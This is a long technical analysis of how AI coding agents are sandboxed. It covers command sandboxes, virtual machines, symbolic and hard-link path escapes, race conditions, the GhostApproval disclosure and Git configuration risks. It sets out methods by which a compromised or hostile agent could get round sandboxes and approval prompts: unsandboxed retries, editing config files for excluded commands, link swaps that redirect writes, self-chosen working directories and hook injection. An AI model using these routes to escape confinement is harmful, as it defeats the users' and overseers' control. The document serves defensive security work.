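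Until the kernel changes, products need another way to handle the exceptions. When a user tells Cursor to hide certain files from the agent, Cursor covers them with copies that the agent's commands can neither read nor change. Finding and covering these files is the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox. Bubblewrap can lay a read-only file over a writable folder directly, and Codex has used Bubblewrap on Linux since version 0.115.

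Bubblewrap sets up its layers before the command starts, so they can't cover a protected file that doesn't exist yet. Claude Code deals with this by putting an empty read-only placeholder where the file would be and removing it after the command ends. Zed warns that an agent working in a folder without a Git repository could create a `.git` folder there. Seatbelt checks its rules at each write, so it can protect files and folders that appear during the session.

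### Who can make exceptions

All these products let some commands run outside the sandbox, because some tools don't work in it. Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS the command-line tools for GitHub, Google's cloud and Terraform may fail to make secure connections from inside it. Users are therefore likely to make exceptions for some of the tools with the most power over systems beyond their own machines, such as Terraform, which manages cloud infrastructure and can delete a company's servers.

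When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt with the word "unsandboxed" in its title, and in auto mode the classifier decides. If an existing allow rule matches the command, the retry is approved without a prompt. Someone who allowed every `curl` command to avoid routine prompts has therefore also allowed `curl` to be retried outside the sandbox. So the decision to run a command unsandboxed still depends on tired users and fallible classifiers, which the sandbox was supposed to make less important.

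A user can also list commands that Claude Code should always start outside the sandbox. Claude Code matches these entries against the command's text, which brings back the problem that the text doesn't determine what the command does. For example, `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file that is often in the project folder. If the user has excluded that command, the agent can edit the file inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it. A strict mode turns off the retries, but excluded commands still run outside the sandbox.

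A repository can also loosen the sandbox's limits. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, the product combines the user's sandbox settings with the project's, including any extra writable paths and network destinations the project specifies. Claude Code also accepts some settings from a repository that loosen the sandbox, unless an administrator has locked it. A sandboxed command can't edit those settings files, but whoever prepared the repository could have written them in advance. The sandbox therefore still depends partly on the user's decision to trust the folder.

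If a program the sandbox requires isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, though it has a setting that makes it refuse to start instead. Zed may also run commands without a sandbox and show a warning. Organisations can take such choices away from individual users. Internally, OpenAI permits Codex's read-only and workspace modes but not its full-access mode, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

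### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. MCP servers are separate programs that give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance that the agent can reach the same files through built-in tools or shell commands, and that a control on one route may not cover the other.

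If a user tells the sandbox to deny reads of `.env`, a shell command that tries to print the file fails, but the agent's own reading tool can still open it unless the user also adds a permission rule. The sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't restrict the agent's web-fetching tool either. Zed confines its web-fetching tool but not its file-editing tool. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes limits that apply both to Codex's built-in file operations and to the commands Codex starts.

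One way to close the gap is to run the whole agent program inside the sandbox. Anthropic publishes its sandbox software as a separate package that can do this, with the same Seatbelt or Bubblewrap restrictions. Hooks, MCP servers and file tools then face the same limits as shell commands. But the agent program needs more access than a single command does, because it has to reach the model's servers and write to its own configuration folder. Unless the user separately protects the sensitive files in that folder, a compromised session can add a hook or a permission rule that takes effect the next time Claude Code starts without the outer sandbox.

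The package is still a beta preview, and its configuration format may change. Anthropic advises users who turn off permission checks to run the whole program inside this package, a container or a virtual machine. It does not consider the built-in command sandbox enough on its own for fully unattended work, even when auto mode reviews the agent's actions.

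## The case for running the agent on a separate machine

A command sandbox leaves the agent on a computer that also holds the developer's keys, logged-in programs and background services, and someone has to write a rule for each of them. Under the typical policy described above, a command could print the developer's Amazon keys because nobody had blocked access to them. On a separate machine, the keys aren't there unless somebody puts them there. This is the main reason to give the agent its own kernel, file system and short-lived credentials. If the user forgets something, the agent usually has too little access rather than too much.

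Anthropic argues that a credential cannot leak from an environment it never enters, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude would have found no cloud credentials to send if it had run on a separate machine without them. The separate machine can be a virtual machine on the developer's laptop or a server in a vendor's data centre.

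### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. An attacker who finds a suitable flaw in that kernel can escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in something the host shares with the virtual machine, to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly.

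In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers microVMs stronger than containers and notes that Amazon uses microVMs to run untrusted code in its cloud. He doesn't make the same claim about Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, which shares the host's kernel but enforces a policy inside it. The gap between containers and virtual machines is also smaller on a Mac, because tools such as Docker Desktop run their Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine.

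Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can act as administrator inside the microVM because the product relies on the hypervisor to contain it. The agent also gets its own Docker Engine, the background service that builds and runs containers. It can therefore use Docker, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's command sandbox, without access to the host's Docker Engine. That access would give the agent control of the developer's whole environment.

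### What a shared folder gives back

The easiest way to give the agent the project is to share the project folder from the host, which Docker Sandboxes does by default. Docker acknowledges that this leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files. The agent can delete uncommitted work, read any `.env` file in the folder, and change files that other programs on the host will run later.

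The agent can also reach files outside the project folder. Docker Sandboxes doesn't follow symbolic links that lead outside, but a hard link is harder to catch because it is a second name for the same file. If a file in the project folder is a hard link to one elsewhere on the host, the agent can read and change that file, since the access rules check only the path inside the folder.

Users can avoid this by sharing no folder or by using Docker's clone mode. Clone mode gives the virtual machine a read-only view of the repository, and the agent works on a private copy. Its edits reach the host only when the developer fetches them with Git. Even an agent with full control of the virtual machine can't use that view to alter the developer's files or Git settings. But it can read everything in the repository's folder, including a `.env` file that Git has never tracked.

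Other convenience features also give sandboxed processes ways to reach the host. By default, Docker Sandboxes forwards requests to the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and uses them on request. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the virtual machine can ask to authenticate with them. Local MCP servers connected through Docker's gateway run on the host. A sandboxed process can also put text on the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting.

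### How Claude Cowork's boundary moved

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its users are less likely than programmers to understand shell commands, so Anthropic didn't want the agent's safety to depend on users approving them. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer.

On the host, the virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and the `.claude` folder. Cowork offers three modes for sharing a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third prevents the agent from deleting files in a careless clean-up, though the agent can presumably still overwrite their contents. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. The virtual machine gets a token with limited permissions that lasts for one session and can be revoked without affecting the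 user's own login.

Cowork originally ran the agent program inside the virtual machine as well. Unlike Claude Code, it therefore had no component outside the sandbox that could let a command run unconfined.

Cowork's agent loop used to run inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether and couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept only shell commands and other code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to reach databases or other programs on the host.

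Anthropic says moving the agent loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. That is fair for code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions now read and write connected folders and fetch web pages directly from the host, under a permission system in the application. A flaw in that system could expose the host's files without anyone breaking out of the virtual machine. Local MCP servers also run as ordinary software on the host, though administrators can turn them off.

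MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026) reports that CERT-FR, the French government's incident response centre, advised in April against using autonomous assistants on workstations until they were stable and proven. The warning covered Cowork despite its design. It did not name Claude Code, but that is hardly evidence that Claude Code is safer.

In May, Anthropic wrote that the hypervisors in its products had been dependable and that the part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself, which let data out through an approved domain. *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported in July that researchers had shown Cowork could reach files anywhere on a Mac. InternetUA's *Claude несподівано отримав повний доступ до Mac* (2026) reported on 27 July that Anthropic had acknowledged the problem and made cloud execution the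 default, but had issued no fix for local mode.

### Moving the work to the vendor's servers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic began running individual subscribers' new Claude Cowork tasks on its own servers, with no option to switch back, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks that subscribers had already started on their own computers stay there, and existing business installations can still run locally.

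Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The only tokens it holds expire within hours, and the credentials for connected services never enter it. All its traffic passes through a proxy that it can't reconfigure. When the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it requests it from the Claude desktop app, which checks that the file is in a connected folder and that the user's permissions allow the request. The session then gets a copy of only that file. The agent can write to connected folders the same way, so the remote sandbox still has a route to the user's computer while the app is open.

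This arrangement reduces the user's privacy, because Anthropic's servers process every local file the agent opens. Anthropic also warns of two smaller inconveniences. Working files the agent doesn't return are lost after the session, and a session can't move between the cloud and the user's computer once it has started.

Anthropic suggests Claude Code for new tasks that must stay on the user's computer. Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default, so someone who leaves the cloud for privacy may get weaker isolation than Cowork's local version provided.

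### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that isolates the agent from the host also hides the agent's activity from this software, which detects only a single opaque process. The software can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the employee's computer.

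As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such records, but it concedes that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of activity, captured Cowork activity, but by October the Compliance API did.

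OpenAI also uses OpenTelemetry for Codex and can send the logs to the systems that collect security teams' alerts. These logs can record which tools the agent used and when the network sandbox blocked something, events that ordinary security software might not be able to interpret. But if the agent starts a script, its log may show only that the script ran, while monitoring software on the machine might have recorded which files the script opened. A company that relies on such records has reason to hesitate before moving its agents into virtual machines.

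### SideKernel: a virtual machine for daily use

Prasakis built SideKernel at the Georgia Institute of Technology to make a local virtual machine convenient for Mac developers, and published it in October 2026. His threat model treats the agent as an adversary with full control inside the virtual machine, whether an attacker or the model's own mistake made it hostile.

One command in a project folder starts a fresh microVM, shares the folder with it and opens Claude Code inside. Claude's login stays in the Mac's keychain. A proxy on the host intercepts the agent's requests to Anthropic and adds the credential before passing them on. The one exception is a first login made inside the virtual machine, where the credential exists briefly before SideKernel moves it to the keychain. The agent can request a file from elsewhere on the Mac, and the user approves the transfer outside the virtual machine.

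Prasakis accepted some risks in return for convenience. The agent can read, edit or destroy anything in the shared folder. When a program inside the agent's machine opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes the port available on the Mac. This helps a developer test a website, but it could also expose a malicious service to the host. The network controls are crude. A switch can block every outside connection except the one to Anthropic's API, but the user can't then allow a particular site, so a developer who wants to install packages has to open the whole network. The user can also save the machine's state for later sessions, and anything harmful installed before the save would presumably come back too.

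Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38.2%) ran them in an isolated environment. Another seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis thinks the share among developers in general is probably much lower. However, seven of the 35 said the sandbox built into their agent was enough, which suggests that the survey counted some people with a command sandbox as having no isolation. The most common reason for never using a sandbox, given by 21 of the 35, was that they had never considered it, so better design may not reach them.

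He then compared SideKernel with four other microVM products on 23 tests. The tests covered file sharing, networking and setup, which were the main complaints in his survey. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel did best on file sharing, passing eight of nine tests, and Docker Sandboxes did best on networking, passing all five.

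Prasakis designed the tests and also built one of the products, so the tie for first place deserves some caution. He used fixed pass-or-fail criteria to limit his own bias. The scores are weak evidence of security in any case, because none of the tests involved trying to break out. SideKernel also had not had a formal security review.

### Terok: a reviewed gateway for Git

A virtual machine doesn't protect a team's main repository if the agent inside can push code straight to it. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) address this problem with an open-source system from a German research centre, described in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*. They first assumed a container would be enough, then added a firewall, a credential vault and a Git gateway.

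The gateway is a separate repository on the host, between the agent and the main repository:

1. Before a task starts, Terok copies the main repository into the gateway, using credentials that the agent never sees.
2. The agent treats the gateway as if it were the project's real remote repository. It can commit, merge and push there without asking anyone.
3. The user reviews the result and forwards the acceptable parts to the main repository.

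The user also decides when to bring new work from the main repository into the gateway, and the agent can't read a branch until the user does so. Agents tend to make many small commits, and this arrangement lets the user check the outcome without checking every step.

That review still has to catch a hidden backdoor, which Vyskočil and colleagues admit is far from trivial. They cite Siddiq and colleagues, who studied more than 33,000 code changes proposed by agents and found that proper review, especially for security, takes people more effort. But one review per task is probably a better use of attention than a stream of approval prompts, since Claude Code users seem to look harder at rare, substantial requests.

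The other safeguards resemble those in SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes. The firewall blocks outside connections by default and prompts the user about new ones through desktop notifications. The vault keeps real credentials outside the container, and a proxy inserts them into the agent's traffic.

However, Terok's isolation is weaker by default. In August 2026 it normally ran each task in a container that shared the host's kernel, and its microVM option was experimental. Vyskočil and colleagues exclude container and microVM escapes from their threat model, and they report no tests of the system against attacks. They also point out that none of these safeguards protects against the company supplying the model, which can read the code the agent works on and send the agent malicious commands. They recommend keeping the option of running a model on one's own hardware.

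### Local tools and instant changes

OpenAI considered running Codex in Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but decided against it. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen says he thought it would provide much stronger isolation. But Codex had to work on the user's actual copy of the project with the user's actual tools, and the virtual machine would have needed to be set up and connected to the host each time. Windows Sandbox also wasn't available on Windows Home. Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac for practical reasons too.

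Prasakis's tests support part of this complaint. In one test, he edited a shared file on the Mac, and with all five products, a program inside the virtual machine received no notification of the change. Many development tools wait for such notifications before they rebuild a program or reload a page, so a tool inside the virtual machine may not react to the edit. Developers also can't test a native Mac application in a Linux virtual machine.

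His survey suggests the problems are milder. Among 33 current and former users of isolated environments, only two complained that their usual tools didn't work inside the environment, and four that it was slow. Eight complained about having to set everything up again, and eight about networking. Engineers can reduce those last two problems, as SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes have done. But people who depend on Mac or Windows tools probably never adopted such an environment, so the survey probably understates how much the tools matter.

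Clone mode and Terok's gateway deliberately delay changes so that the developer can review them before they reach the host or the team. This suits a long task that the agent does alone better than a session in which the developer and the agent take turns editing the same file. The choice also depends on the type of project. A web service that will run on Linux servers can probably be developed entirely in a virtual machine, but a Mac application needs at least some of its builds and tests run on the host, where a command sandbox may be the only confinement available.

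## Can file writes be kept inside the project folder?

Someone who opens an agent in one folder probably expects it to leave the rest of the disk alone. That is hard to guarantee because programs refer to files by name, and the operating system may resolve a name that appears to be inside the folder to a file outside it.

Suppose a project contains a symbolic link named `settings.json` that points to `.zshrc` in the developer's home directory. The Mac's default shell runs the commands in `.zshrc` whenever the developer opens a terminal, so anyone who can write to that file can run programs as the developer. Git stores symbolic links, so the link can arrive when the developer clones the project. The developer then asks the agent to update `settings.json`.

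If the agent uses a sandboxed command to write through a link that points outside the project folder, the write fails because the kernel follows the link and applies the sandbox's rules to the file it reaches. But the sandbox doesn't cover the editing tools in Claude Code and Zed, so the agent program has to work out where their writes will go, and vendors have got this wrong in several ways.

### Comparing the path's text

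The simplest check uses only the path in the request. It rejects paths that start from the top of the disk and paths that contain `..`, which means the parent folder, and allows the rest. If `settings.json` is a symbolic link to a `.zshrc` file outside the project, the check allows the write and the edit changes `.zshrc`.

Rules that block particular files can fail in the same way. According to OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Claude Code ignored symbolic links when it enforced deny rules, so the agent could reach a forbidden file through a link. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120. A few months later, GCVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) described almost the same flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7. Anthropic's *Changelog* then lists a related flaw under version 2.1.251, where the search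 tools had not applied deny rules to files they reached through a linked folder. The mistake probably kept coming back because every tool that accepts a path has to check for links.

Mac file systems usually treat `.env` and `.ENV` as the same file, so a rule that blocks only the exact spelling `.env` won't stop a write to `.ENV`.

### Resolving the path first

A better check first has the operating system resolve the path, replacing each symbolic link with its target until no links remain. `settings.json` then becomes the full path of `.zshrc`, which is outside the project folder, and the program can refuse the edit or show the user the real destination.

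A file that doesn't exist yet has no real path to resolve, so Commey's broker resolves the part of the path that exists, adds the remaining names as written, and forbids `..` among them. Those names keep the agent's capitalization. In an early version, a request to create `.VSCODE/tasks.json` therefore matched no rule, although an editor on a Mac would later open that file as the protected `.vscode/tasks.json`. Commey fixed this by ignoring case in every rule.

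Hard links are more difficult to handle because they have no target path to look up. A file system identifies each file by an inode number, and a folder is essentially a list of names with their inode numbers. A hard link is a second, equally valid name with the same inode number. If `settings.json` were a hard link to `.zshrc`, resolving it would return `settings.json`, and the check would pass.

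The file system counts each file's names, or hard links, so a program can tell that a file has other names without knowing where they are. Commey's broker asks for approval before it reads a file with more than one name, and it refuses to start any program while the project folder contains one. This also blocks programs in some harmless projects, because Git can create hard links when it copies a repository from elsewhere on the same disk.

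Hard links are less of a threat than symbolic links in a freshly cloned project. Git doesn't store hard links, so something has to create them on the developer's machine. The macOS sandbox treats making a hard link as a write to the original file, so a command that can write only in the project folder can't make one to `.zshrc`. The danger comes from hard links that existed before the session or that an unsandboxed program made.

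A resolved path can also become outdated before the program uses it. If `settings.json` is an ordinary file when the program checks it but a link when the program opens it, the write follows the link. An agent can exploit this check-to-use gap unusually easily because it can start another program that keeps changing the folder while the agent makes requests. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had a function that was supposed to write only within a given folder. GitLab records that an attacker could redirect a link after the function resolved the path but before it wrote the file. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.3.1.

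### How a sandboxed program misdirected Claude Code

Even if the repository contains no such link, a command can create one. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) describes a flaw in which Claude Code's sandbox let commands create symbolic links that pointed outside the project folder. The commands couldn't write through these links, but Claude Code's own file writer, which was not sandboxed, would follow them and write outside the folder without asking the user. Neither program could have done this alone without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64, and the advisory appeared in April 2026.

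Three months later, researchers at the security company CodeAnt AI found a subtler version on macOS. Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* explains that Claude Code's editing tool already resolved the path twice, once when deciding on permission and again shortly before writing. It then created any missing folders and opened the path by name, which resolved it once more. Between the second check and the opening, a sandboxed program could replace a parent folder with a link, and the edit would land outside the project.

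The tool protected only the last name in the path against links. In `docs/images/logo.svg`, it protected `logo.svg`, but `docs` and `images` could still be replaced with links. Replacing them didn't change the path's text, so every check of the text still passed.

Jha's team ran several controls to show that the swap was responsible. Claude Code refused a direct edit to the outside file, and the sandbox blocked the hostile program from writing to it directly. The same edit without the swap did not change the outside file. With the swap, Claude Code replaced the outside file and logged no permission denials in three consecutive runs. In a further test, the overwritten file was source code in a neighbouring project, where a development tool detected the change and ran the code. Jha notes that the code ran only because that tool was already watching the file.

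Anthropic rated the report as high severity on 24 July 2026. It lists the fix in version 2.1.251, covering the tools that read, write and edit files, but does not explain how the fix works. rulestack (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-88968 in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect*. A third check of the path just before the write would have narrowed the gap without closing it, because the program would still have had to look up the name again to write the file.

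### Opening one folder at a time

The way to close the gap is to stop looking up the whole path by name. When a program opens a folder, the operating system gives it a handle, which continues to refer to that folder even if something else takes over its name. Jha recommends using handles throughout, and Commey's broker does so. A write goes roughly like this:

1. The program opens the project folder.
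2. It opens the next folder in the resolved path relative to the one it already holds, and tells the kernel to fail if that name is a symbolic link.
3. It repeats this until it holds the folder that will contain the file.
4. It writes the new contents to a temporary file there, then renames that file over the old one.

The path has already been resolved, so it should contain no links. If the program finds one while following the path, something has changed since the check, and it should stop. A project's legitimate links still work as long as they point inside the folder.

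The final rename protects `.zshrc` if `settings.json` turns into a link at the last moment. Renaming a file over a symbolic link replaces the link and doesn't touch its target. If `settings.json` is a hard link to `.zshrc`, the rename makes `settings.json` the name of a new file, and `.zshrc` keeps its old contents. A developer who gave one file two names on purpose may be annoyed that they no longer match, but that is a much smaller problem than an overwritten `.zshrc`.

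This protects only the agent program's own writes. If `settings.json` is hard-linked to a shared file, a test script that opens it and writes into it directly will change the shared file too, so Commey's broker checks for hard links before it starts any program.

Opening folders one at a time also doesn't detect when two ordinary folders have swapped names. Suppose the agent may write in `docs` but needs approval to write in `.github`, which can hold instructions for GitHub to run on its servers. If another program swaps the two names after the check, an edit meant for `docs` goes into the folder that was `.github`. The write involves no link and stays inside the project folder, but it reaches a file that the policy was supposed to protect.

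Commey found a simpler form of this in the broker. A script could write a file in a folder with an unrestricted name and then rename the folder to `.github`. The sandbox's rule covered everything below `.github` but not the folder itself, so it didn't block the renaming. The corrected rules prevent programs from creating, renaming or removing any folder named in a restriction.

### Confirming that it is the same object

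To catch a substitution that involves no links, the program has to record which file it checked. It can save the file's inode number and the disk that holds it, then compare both with those of the file it has opened. Commey's broker does this for reads, and the read fails if either value differs. Jha recommends the same comparison for folders whenever a program has to close a folder and reopen it.

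An approval should also depend on which file a path leads to. If a user allows the agent to read a test certificate through a link, and the link later points to `.env`, the approval should no longer count. Commey at first tied approvals only to the text of the request, so an approval for the certificate still worked after a script redirected the link.

The number identifies a file but not its contents, so it still matches if another program edits the same file between the check and the use. The agent may then read something the user didn't expect, or overwrite a colleague's change. A program can detect such edits by recording a fingerprint of the contents, but it will then refuse operations more often in a folder where several programs are busy.

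### When the boundary is in the wrong place

All these checks compare a file's location with the project folder, so they are of little use if the program has the wrong folder set as the project. OpenAI's Codex had this problem in 2025. The model can specify a working directory, the folder where a command starts. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat that directory as the sandbox's writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session.

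A model influenced by a hostile file could therefore set its own boundary. It would not have needed a disguised `settings.json`, because a command started in the home directory could have written openly to `.zshrc`. The kernel would have correctly enforced a boundary that was in the wrong place. The flaw did not affect the block on network access. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.39.0 in September 2025 by basing the boundary on where the user started the session and resolving that path before using it.

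The user can also approve one change to the boundary and end up with another. Zed describes how this could happen on Linux, where its sandbox uses Bubblewrap. An agent that can already write in the project folder asks for write access to one of its subfolders. The request looks redundant but harmless, so the user agrees. Before Zed builds the sandbox, a second agent replaces the subfolder with a link to the home directory. Bubblewrap would then follow the link and make the real home directory writable inside the sandbox.

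Until that point, the link would not have helped the agents, because they had no write access to the home directory. The only danger is between the user's click and the creation of the sandbox. Zed puts this interval at a few hundred microseconds, but notes that attackers can lengthen it and keep trying until they succeed once.

Zed's design fails closed, meaning it doesn't run the command if it detects the swap. Once the name points to a different location, the program has no safe way to carry out what the user approved. The user can ask for the command again, but running it after the swap may give the agent access to the whole home directory.

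### GhostApproval

Many products ask the user before writing outside the project folder. The prompt is then part of the protection, so it matters whether it names the link or the link's real target. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, tested six coding assistants on projects much like the `settings.json` example. All six could write outside the project folder through a link, and none clearly showed the user the real target before the write.

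| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the write | Accepted; CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed on 27 May, in language server 1.69.0 |
| Augment | No prompt, for reads or writes | Acknowledged on 24 February | No fix |
| Claude Code | An edit prompt with the link's name | Rejected as outside the threat model | Newer versions resolve the link and warn |
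| Cursor | A preview of the edit under the link's name | Accepted; CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed on 5 June, in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission prompt with the link's name | Accepted; still considering a CVE number | Fixed on 22 May |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged on 23 June | No fix |

SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* gave the same account that week. It also notes that Google owns Wiz, a possible conflict of interest because Google's Antigravity was among the products tested, although the report rates Antigravity's flaw as critical.

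The tools in the table failed in different ways. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote the file first and offered to reverse the change afterwards, which is too late if another program has already read the file. Augment didn't ask at all. In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user decided before the write, but based on a name that hid where the write would go.

In several cases the model's reasoning identified the link's true target. Wiz found that in Claude Code, the reasoning described the project file as a link to a settings file, but the confirmation prompt mentioned only an edit to `project_settings.json`. The agent program, which produced the prompt, apparently had not resolved the path or did not display the result. This is a good reason not to rely on the model to check for links, because it can identify one and still go ahead, and the user may never see what it found.

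### The dispute over Claude Code's prompt

Anthropic closed the report a day after receiving it. It replied that users must confirm they trust a folder before a session starts, and that this user had also approved the edit. A malicious link inside a trusted folder therefore fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to preventing. On this view, the program respected the user's two decisions, and those decisions were at fault.

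Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If a user sees `project_settings.json` but the edit will change a file that controls access to their machine, they can't judge the request, and the approval is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz did not claim to have settled the question, but it said that a majority of the vendors had treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, although its own table shows fixes from only half of them, three out of six.

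Other vendors have sided with Anthropic on a similar attack. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (May 2026) describes a project that disguises a change to the agent's configuration as an ordinary file copy. OpenAI declined to treat this as a flaw in Codex because the user approves the copy. Google took the same position on its command-line agents and classed the case as users attacking themselves, although it fixed Antigravity's prompt that same month. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about links. xAI and GitHub had not replied by 27 May.

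On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that Claude Code's editing prompts had included a warning about symbolic links since version 2.1.32. Anthropic had released that version on 5 February, after an internal review and nine days before the report arrived. But Wiz says it tested version 2.1.42, which should have had the warning. Either the warning didn't cover this case or one of the version numbers is wrong.

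Adversa AI found that Claude Code 2.1.128 still didn't show where a shell command would copy a file to, and that the next release partly fixed this. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since a warning in the editing prompt would not affect shell commands. Wiz reported that by version 2.1.173, Claude Code resolved links and warned users before writing to sensitive files.

The fix may not have reached every version of the product. 송태섭 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reported on 17 November that, according to a researcher, version 2.1.322 of Claude Code's VS Code extension still shows only the link's path, while the command-line program shows the real one. The extension has more than 30 million installations. Anthropic again closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability, reportedly answering that the prompt itself is the safeguard and that the details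 displayed in it are not part of the security control.

The researcher responded by asking why Claude Code prompts for these edits at all if trusting a folder means trusting every link in it. This seems to me the weak point in Anthropic's position.

The prompt exists for cases in which trusting the folder is not enough, and a wrong file name does the most damage in those cases. A folder can also become unsafe long after the user accepted it. If an attacker takes over a colleague's account and commits a symbolic link into a shared project, the user receives the link with the next update.

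Anthropic's decisions are more consistent than they may look. It treated as vulnerabilities the two flaws that let Claude Code write outside the folder without asking, and it treats misleading prompts as something to improve, without guaranteeing that prompts will be accurate. Microsoft takes a similar approach to User Account Control. But users have no easy way to know that Anthropic makes a weaker commitment to showing the right path than to asking before a write. The researcher advises them to resolve the path in a terminal before approving, which works, but people who approve nearly every prompt are unlikely to do it often.

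In Claude Code's auto mode, neither the user nor the classifier reviews edits inside the project folder, so better permission prompts don't help. Keeping writes inside the folder depends on the program correctly determining whether each file is in it.

### Which guarantee is achievable

An agent program can guarantee that its own file tools write only inside the project folder. It must take the boundary from the user's choice of folder, reach each file through handles without following links, and replace files instead of modifying them in place. The kernel can provide a similar guarantee for commands the program starts if the sandbox covers the right folder and no hard link in that folder already points to a file outside it. Neither guarantee covers hooks, local MCP servers or commands that run outside the sandbox.

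Commey says the broker will act only on the object it checked, provided nothing outside the system changes the project folder during a request. The broker can enforce this condition for the programs it starts, because it handles one request at a time and doesn't let those programs leave background processes running. But it can't control changes made by the developer's editor, a file-syncing service or a `git pull` in another window.

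A write that follows no links stays inside the project folder as long as no other program moves the destination folder out while the agent program holds it open. This condition is fairly mild. A program that can write only in the project folder can rearrange everything there but can't move a folder out. A program with wider access could, and the write would go with the folder. But if that program were hostile, it could write to `.zshrc` directly, without the agent.

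Guaranteeing that a write reaches the exact file the user approved is much harder than keeping it inside the project folder, because any other program that can write there could replace the file just before the write. Such programs are usually running during ordinary development, including test runners, development servers and, for some users, other agents working in the same folder. A product could give each agent its own copy of the project, as Docker's clone mode does, or pause other programs during each write, though few developers would tolerate the pauses.

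## Can an agent run Git safely in a repository someone else prepared?

A repository's settings can name programs for Git to run, so an agent that uses Git to check which files have changed may start a program that a stranger chose. The risk depends mainly on how the repository reached the developer's machine. A zip file can contain such settings, while an ordinary clone doesn't copy them. But a clone can still bring in a second repository hidden among the project's files, which can have its own settings.

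### How Git finds a repository and its settings

Someone who types `git status` doesn't usually specify a repository, so Git looks for one. It checks the current folder for a `.git` folder, then each folder above it until it finds one. The user can skip the search by naming a repository on the command line or in the `GIT_DIR` environment variable.

Git also accepts bare repositories during this search. A bare repository has no working files and keeps Git's records directly in a folder, which can have any name. Servers often store projects this way. Commey notes that Git recognises a bare repository by a file called `HEAD` and subfolders called `objects` and `refs`.

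Git merges settings from several levels. System settings cover the whole machine, user settings cover one account, repository settings cover one project, and command-line settings apply to a single command. When settings conflict, Git generally uses the one with the narrowest scope, so a repository can override the user's settings, and the command line can override the repository's.

Git ignores a few safety settings when they come from the repository. Git's *Documentation* calls the other configuration levels protected configuration, on the grounds that an attacker who controls them "can do plenty of harm without Git". An attacker can much more easily supply a repository that contains hostile settings.

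### Settings that name programs

Four kinds of setting matter most here:

- The file-system monitor, `core.fsmonitor`, names a program that tells Git which files have changed, so that Git doesn't have to examine every file in a large project.
- Hooks can come from the repository's `.git` folder or from another folder that a setting names.
- A diff driver replaces Git's own way of comparing two versions of a file, which is useful for formats such as images.
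- A filter converts files as Git stores or retrieves them. Git LFS, a popular extension for handling large files, depends on filters.

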